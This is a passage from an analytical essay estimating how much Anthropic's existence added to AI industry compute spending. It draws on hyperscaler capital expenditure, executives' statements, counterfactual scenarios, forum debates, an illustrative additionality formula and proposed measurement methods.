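Anthropic was also reacting to OpenAI. Reuters reported that around the end of 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. When journalists asked Anthropic about the memo, it referred them to a statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, that the company needed a new deal with Google and Broadcom to keep up with its growth. Budgets that rise together could therefore reflect OpenAI's effect on Anthropic, or strong demand for both companies' products, as easily as Anthropic's effect on OpenAI.

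### Capital expenditure at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

The table shows capital expenditure by the three hyperscalers and Meta, taken from their annual accounts, and their plans at the start of 2026, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's figures are for years ending in June and exclude finance leases.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 |
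| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 | About 200 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | No annual figure |

AI industry spending kept accelerating in 2026. The totals in the table also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, especially at Amazon.

Anthropic can't have caused much of the increase in 2024. The four companies spent nearly $80 billion more than in 2023, a rise of over 50 percent, while Anthropic's revenue that year was only $386 million. ChatGPT had already shown the industry that there was a mass market for AI. If Anthropic affected these budgets at all in 2024, it did so mainly by causing ChatGPT to launch earlier.

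Executives' best-known explanations for the increases did not single out Anthropic. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was much riskier than investing too much. In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, listed uses for the new capacity, including model development at Google DeepMind, Google's own services and demand from cloud customers.

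Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, repeatedly told analysts that customers wanted more capacity than the company had. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the $200 billion plan by citing demand for the company's existing services, as well as opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted enough compute in case very advanced AI arrived early, and that Meta could use any surplus in its main business.

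These statements are imperfect evidence because executives choose what to tell investors, and customer demand sounds like a safer reason to spend $100 billion than fear of a competitor. Pichai and Zuckerberg admitted to worrying about investing too little, which is close to the fear that the crowding-in claim requires. But they described a general risk of missing an important technology, and several companies could have created that risk without Anthropic.

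### Building for Anthropic or against it

Amazon and Google have also built data centres because Anthropic is their customer. This raises their capital expenditure, but it isn't crowding in, because Anthropic's compute bill already includes the rent. An example of crowding in would be Google buying extra chips to train Gemini because Claude was winning customers.

Most of the construction that can be linked to Anthropic, such as Amazon's campus in Indiana, was for Anthropic's own use. An analyst who attributed a jump in Google's capital expenditure after its deals with Anthropic to competition from Anthropic would be counting Anthropic's own spending as Google's reaction.

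OpenAI is the larger customer at most of the other cloud companies. AIStockWire attributes all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in contracts to OpenAI, and $250 billion of the roughly $300 billion at Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with the two developers together. Anthropic accounts for at least $110 billion of that, which leaves up to $138 billion for OpenAI. These companies would therefore have done much of their building without Anthropic, unless OpenAI's own plans depended on Anthropic.

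Google is the most likely of the four to have spent more to compete with Anthropic. It sells rival models to the same businesses, has its own coding tools and had the profits to pay for more research in 2025. The first three premises could therefore hold. The fourth is doubtful, because OpenAI was threatening Google's search business, which is worth far more than its coding tools. Alphabet publishes no figure for DeepMind's compute bill, so outsiders can't check whether it rose in response to Claude's success.

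Access to Claude may have reduced the other companies' need to spend. Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers and has used it in its Alexa assistant. Microsoft added Claude to its Copilot products in 2025, and Meta is a large customer. Without a partner that had a leading model, Amazon might have spent more on its own models or paid for frontier capability some other way. Amazon and Microsoft both kept developing their own models, so any substitution was incomplete, and its size is unknown. Substitution would lower A even while Anthropic's rent payments raised the same companies' capital expenditure.

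### Anthropic's calls for restraint

Anthropic has also tried to persuade its rivals to be more careful. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei said that some AI companies were "YOLO-ing", internet slang for taking reckless risks. According to Kim, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and that some of them did not seem to understand the risks they were taking.

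OpenAI gave investors its lower figure of $600 billion that same month, but there is no sign that Amodei's criticism was the reason, and investors had their own doubts about OpenAI's plans. By April OpenAI was using Amodei's words to argue to investors that Anthropic's caution had left it short of compute. Anthropic was by then signing its largest compute deal so far. The episode may have strengthened OpenAI's case for heavy spending, because a company has a reason to order more compute when a competitor appears to regret its caution.

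Amodei went further in September 2026 and called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of frontier development. He wrote that this would need an antitrust waiver, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

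The lawsuit makes it risky for the companies to agree on anything that looks like a budget limit. It could even discourage them from announcing separate cuts close together, in case a court treats the announcements as evidence of an agreement.

No published budget shows that rivals cut their compute spending in response to Amodei's call. A few days after the call, the Financial Times reported OpenAI's plan for $856 billion, but the plan dates from July. OpenAI also postponed its listing, and Altman attributed the delay to AI safety. The delay could make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, but it wasn't a decision to spend less.

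In November, OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of capacity from the cloud company TensorWave for six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. The first machines should be available in the first half of 2027 and all of them by early 2028. The contract is part of an existing partnership between OpenAI and the chip maker AMD, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, so it shows that OpenAI was continuing with its earlier plans and isn't evidence that it had added to them.

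Anthropic's call for slower development is a weak signal to rivals that they can safely spend less, because Anthropic can't cancel most of its compute contracts. A rival that saw only those contracts would expect Anthropic to keep growing. Slower development also doesn't necessarily mean lower budgets, since Anthropic could train new models more slowly and still need most of this compute to serve customers.

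If construction slows, it will be hard to tell whether Amodei's call contributed. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 data-centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, months before he made it. After the midterm elections in November, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some of the company's projects might face delays, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*. OpenAI was also having trouble raising money that autumn, which could reduce its spending regardless of Amodei's call.

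## What the industry would have spent without Anthropic

How much the industry would have spent without Anthropic depends partly on where the company's founders would have worked and who would have received its investors' money. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI, another company might have grown to a similar size, or nobody might have taken Anthropic's place. Even a complete record of how OpenAI and Google reacted to Anthropic would therefore not be enough to determine the amount.

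### Three versions of history

| | Who has the talent | Where Amazon's and Google's money goes | Serious competitors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders stay at OpenAI | OpenAI | Their own models at first; Amazon perhaps funds OpenAI later | A stronger OpenAI and Google, with Meta and xAI behind |
| Another company takes Anthropic's place | The new company, which hires from OpenAI and Google | The new company | As many as today |
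| Nobody takes its place | Google, universities and small start-ups | Their own models and data centres, or OpenAI | OpenAI and Google, with Meta and xAI behind |

Keeping Anthropic's founders would probably have made OpenAI stronger. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. With them, OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 sooner and ordered more compute. But the founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, so if they had stayed, they might instead have slowed the company down or left later for Google.

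Amazon would have had trouble finding a partner as good as Anthropic in 2023. OpenAI was hardly an option, because Microsoft was its main backer and exclusive cloud provider. Amazon's cloud customers could choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic and Cohere. But Amazon was then the only one of the three largest cloud companies without a big stake in a model developer, according to the AI Now Institute's *Amazon's Partnership with Anthropic Shows Size Matters in the AI Industry*. *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (Ludlow, Day and Bass, 2023) describes the investment as an attempt to catch up in generative AI.

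That obstacle was gone by 2026, when Amazon invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Anthropic, Amazon could therefore have invested even more in OpenAI that year, but in 2023 it would probably have spent the money on its own models or on a weaker start-up.

Google needed Anthropic less than Amazon did because it owned DeepMind. *What is Anthropic?* (Confino, 2023) reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic before Amazon's deal. Google could have used the money and chips at DeepMind instead.

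Another company could have taken Anthropic's place. Amazon might have backed Cohere or Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022 that raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. More of OpenAI's staff might also have left to start companies. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, both left in 2024 and started companies that each raised billions of dollars.

However, money and chips alone don't produce an equal competitor. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, less than a year after Inflection's large funding round. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model and that xAI is so marginal that it can't use its own data centre. This may be too harsh, and both companies' spending counts towards the industry total whatever the quality of their models. Together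 they used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. But their difficulties suggest that an equal replacement for Anthropic was far from certain. Anthropic also competed with all these companies for staff and customers, so some of them might have done better without it.

If nobody had taken Anthropic's place, OpenAI and Google would have had less reason to hurry. The effect could have been large because, in most contest models, removing one of a few competitors matters more than removing one of many.

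An estimate also has to specify how much of history it changes. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes a world in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never talked to the people who went on to start DeepMind and OpenAI. That would change Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, so comparing that world with ours would not isolate Anthropic's effect. A much smaller change would be for Anthropic to exist but turn down Amazon's money. Its founders would still have competed with OpenAI, probably with more of Google's money.

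### The argument about Anthropic's founding

Much of the published debate comes from forums about AI risk. People there mostly argue about how soon very powerful AI will arrive, not about spending, but they disagree about the same counterfactuals.

Amazon's investment set off one such argument in September 2023, on the EA Forum post *Amazon to invest up to USD4 billion in Anthropic*. Nick Laing wrote that the deal moved him further towards thinking that Anthropic's creation had been bad for the world. Another commenter replied that Amazon would otherwise have put its billions into a company with no interest in making AI safe. On this view, Anthropic works like a tax on AI investment, with roughly half the money paying for safety research, a figure the commenter called a rough guess. The share of compute used for safety research doesn't affect total spending, because the total includes all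 of it.

A third commenter doubted that Amazon would have found such a company. Anthropic's founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's success with its GPT models, so without them there might have been no other start-up that could compete with OpenAI. Someone then asked why a new company couldn't hire people from the leading developers.

Another participant named xAI and Inflection as alternatives and suggested that both started only because Anthropic had intensified the race. Someone replied that they would probably have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The participant who had named them still doubted that they would have raised so much money so quickly without Anthropic.

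The evidence on xAI favours the reply. When Elon Musk launched the company in 2023, he said he wanted to create a "third option" to OpenAI and Google, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). He also thought it unrealistic to pause AI development. He had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it, which gave him a motive that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Inflection is harder to explain by ChatGPT alone, because it was founded several months before ChatGPT launched, but ChatGPT can still explain why investors gave Inflection more than a billion dollars the following year.

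A similar exchange took place under Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023). Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A commenter guessed that Anthropic had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly by causing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The commenter argued that Google had not been a serious competitor at the time, so OpenAI could have taken longer between releases if Anthropic had not existed.

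Karnofsky replied that launching a product a few months early doesn't bring powerful AI forward by the same number of months, because research and training would have continued anyway. He said that if ChatGPT created so much excitement that money and staff then arrived as fast as they could, an earlier launch would have started the boom earlier. But if investment depends on how capable the best visible models are, ChatGPT's launch date mattered little as long as GPT-4 came out on time. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

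In a debate under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post about the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT on human feedback, one participant estimated that ChatGPT's launch led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The participant attributed this mainly to an arms race between Google and Microsoft and a higher valuation for OpenAI. Another participant accepted that ChatGPT could have added $10 billion to a broadly defined total of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The estimate looks low in hindsight, because ChatGPT would have to account for only an eighth of the 2024 rise in capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to reach $10 billion.

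*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* suggests that Anthropic's founding, along with Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, probably brought powerful AI significantly closer, but that the company's continued presence now brings it only a little closer. As one of two or three real competitors, Anthropic still pushes OpenAI to release models less carefully. Another developer can also make advanced AI seem more real to other companies and governments, which may then fear missing out.

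Anthropic argues that its safety work requires being at the frontier. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company says the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and explained his reasons that July in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said a frontier company could develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, try out policies that governments could later require, and find out what advanced models can do.

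He also expected that if everyone who shared his concerns stopped working on AI capabilities, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". He would welcome slower progress in itself but thought such a withdrawal would be bad overall.

Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, as 80,000 Hours notes. His claim is about leaving in 2025, when several other companies were already spending heavily. It doesn't show that those companies would have spent as much if nobody had founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky's comments from 2023 suggest he saw a difference between the two situations. He wrote that he had been more worried in mid-2022 about a careful developer speeding up the race, and that ChatGPT's release had since made any further acceleration smaller.

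Karnofsky and Anthropic's critics therefore agree that the risk of accelerating the race was greatest in the early years. If so, Anthropic's first few hundred million dollars may have raised total industry spending by much more per dollar than the tens of billions that followed.

### Combining the effects

The effects on capital, chips, customers and rivals' plans can go into a single formula for the additionality ratio:

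A = 1 − c − b + r

The 1 is the dollar Anthropic spends. For each such dollar, rivals spend c less because Anthropic takes capital and chips they would have used, b less because they lose revenue to it, and r more in reaction to it.

This assumes that nobody takes Anthropic's place. Let p be the chance that an equal competitor would have appeared. If one had, it would have spent as much as Anthropic and provoked the same reactions, so the total would be no different. The expected ratio is then

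(1 − p) × A

The three cases below are illustrations, not estimates. The last two columns use Anthropic's 19 percent share of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025 and assume that spending triples each year.

| Case | c | b | r | A | Expected ratio if p = 0.5 | Fall in total without Anthropic | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 3% | 10 days |
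| Middle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 9% | 1 month |
| High | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 15% | Just under 2 months |

Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 cost OpenAI's private funding round at most about 16 cents for each dollar Anthropic raised. That makes 0.5 look high for c in this period, although OpenAI might have raised money in other ways without Anthropic. Scarce chips can also lower c. In the earlier example with a supply elasticity of 2, rivals used less compute after the entrant arrived but spent about 18 cents more for each dollar the entrant spent. A calculation in units of compute would therefore need a higher c than one in dollars.

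Competition for customers could explain a value of 0.2 for b. Suppose rivals lose 50 cents of revenue for every dollar Anthropic earns and cut their compute spending by 23 cents for each dollar of lost revenue. Anthropic spends about 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, so b is 0.5 × 0.23 / 0.57, or about 0.2. The cut could be smaller while investors are willing to cover OpenAI's losses.

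The best available comparison for r is the $256 billion increase in OpenAI's five-year plan. If Anthropic caused all of that increase, r would be about 0.7. r would match the middle case if Anthropic caused about two fifths of the increase, and the low case if it caused about a seventh. Any extra spending by Google in response to Anthropic would add to r.

These inputs leave out the possibility that rumours about Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic had spent very little by then, so if the rumours brought the boom forward, the ratio of added industry spending to Anthropic's own spending would be enormous for 2022. The ratio would be much smaller if it included everything Anthropic has spent since, and most of the added spending would have happened later anyway.

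The table below starts from the middle case with p at 0.5, where the expected ratio is 0.45, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of an equal competitor | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.72 to 0.18 |
| r, reaction | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.35 to 0.70 |
| c, capital and chips | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.30 |
| b, lost revenue | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.50 to 0.40 |

The answer depends most on p, the chance of an equal competitor, which is also the input with the least evidence. It depends second most on r, rivals' reaction. If new evidence narrowed p to a range less than about 0.4 wide, the uncertainty about r would matter more.

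For Anthropic to have added more than it spent, r must still be high. With p at 0.5 and c and b at their middle values, rivals would have to add more than $1.40 for every dollar Anthropic spends. If no replacement was possible, 40 cents would be enough.

The inputs also affect each other. When capital is scarce, c is high, but rivals who want to respond to Anthropic can't raise the money, so r is low. The combinations in the low and high cases are therefore more plausible than a high c with a high r. If a researcher compared OpenAI's total budget with and without Anthropic, the difference would already include the effects of lost funding, lost customers and fear. Subtracting c and b from that difference would count the lost funding and customers twice and make A too low.

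Karnofsky's claim that rivals would take all the capital implies that c is near 1. With the middle values of b and r, A would be only 0.1 even without a replacement. OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion in late 2026 suggests that many of Anthropic's investors did not see the two companies as interchangeable.

The formula needs one more term if the founders would have stayed at OpenAI. Suppose that with them OpenAI would have spent an extra 40 cents for each dollar Anthropic spends. The middle case then falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If that history has a 30 percent chance, an equal replacement 40 percent and no replacement 30 percent, the expected ratio is

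0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.42

A replacement could also have been smaller than Anthropic or arrived later. If it were certain to appear but would have spent half as much, the result would be roughly the same as with p at 0.5.

### How researchers could measure the effect

One approach is to compare rivals' spending plans just before and after Anthropic's announcements. If Google usually raised its budget after a new Claude model but not at other times, that would suggest it was reacting to Anthropic.

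Developers often release models close together, which makes it hard to link a change in spending to one release. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. When Alphabet announced a much larger budget in February 2026, it could have been responding to Claude, to the success of its own model or to the demand that both had created. Rivals may also hear about a model before its release, as OpenAI apparently did in 2022, and change their plans early.

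Better models are the most serious problem because they can lead both Anthropic and its rivals to spend more, like the shared causes Cockburn and Henderson had to allow for in drug research. If a new training method leads Anthropic and OpenAI each to spend another $10 billion to serve new customers, a researcher who compared only the two budgets might conclude that r is 1 when it is zero.

Even without this problem, the effect could be too small to see. Participants in the debate under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* discussed how much of the variation in AI investment one event could explain. Suppose that other causes make total investment differ from its forecast by $100 billion in a typical year. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each would be enough to produce that much variation, because they partly cancel out. To distinguish a single $10 billion effect from chance,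 using the usual statistical standard of about two standard errors, a researcher would need

(2 × 100 / 10)² = 400

independent observations. There have been far fewer Anthropic announcements than that. Data on individual companies would be less noisy, but OpenAI's spending plans reach the public only occasionally.

Investors' records could give a better estimate of c. Investors in popular funding rounds often get fewer shares than they asked for. Suppose two similar funds each want $1 billion of Anthropic shares, and one gets the full amount while the other gets half. If the second fund then puts $100 million more into OpenAI than the first, Anthropic displaced 20 cents of OpenAI's funding for each extra dollar it raised. This comparison partly avoids the problem of better models, because both funds saw the same models.

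The comparison works only if luck decided who got the Anthropic shares. Companies tend to favour investors they know and value, and those investors may also have better access to OpenAI. An improvement in Claude might lead an enthusiastic fund both to try harder to get Anthropic shares and to buy more shares in every other developer. The comparison would also show the effect of Anthropic taking slightly less money, not the effect of Anthropic never existing.

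Comparing other entrants could help show how a new developer affects its rivals' spending. xAI raised billions of dollars and bought huge numbers of chips but attracted few business customers, so any effect it had on rivals came mainly through fear and competition for capital and chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer financed by a hedge fund, raised no money from American investors and had limited access to advanced American chips, so it affected American rivals mainly through fear and competition for customers. If rivals cut spending after xAI's entry but not after DeepSeek's, competition for capital and chips would be a likely reason.

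DeepSeek's R1 model shows how hard such a comparison is to interpret. It was cheap to use and nearly as good as the leading American models. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced capital expenditure plans for the year of around $75 billion and $100 billion, well above what they had spent in 2024. R1 had clearly not led them to cut back, but they must have prepared most of these plans before it appeared. R1 was also one of several new models that work through problems step by step and so use more compute per answer, which means the advance that made DeepSeek competitive also gave its rivals another reason to buy chips.

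xAI's setbacks in 2026 might look like a chance to see what happens when a competitor leaves. When it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May, DIGITIMES wrote that Musk had abandoned frontier competition, and Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* argued that he would not have made the deal if he were ahead. But xAI continued to release new models that summer, so it had not really left. Its problems also coincided with Anthropic's rapid growth, which improvements in Claude helped to cause. Any rise in rivals' spending afterwards could reflect those improvements instead of xAI's weaker position.

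The ideal event would hurt or help Anthropic without affecting anyone else's models or customers. Bloom and colleagues used differences in state tax incentives for this purpose, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a change in California's tax rules would affect both. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 is more promising because it concerned Anthropic alone, although OpenAI could win some of the defence work. However, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so any damage was too small to be much of a guide to how rivals respond when Anthropic weakens.

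Internal budget papers might be more conclusive than any of these comparisons. If OpenAI's board approved one compute budget before a Claude release and a larger one afterwards, the papers might show which competitors and sales forecasts managers used to justify the increase. The consumers' lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI down could bring some of these documents into court. Even then, a manager who wanted a bigger budget for other reasons might have warned about Anthropic because that was the easiest way to persuade the board.
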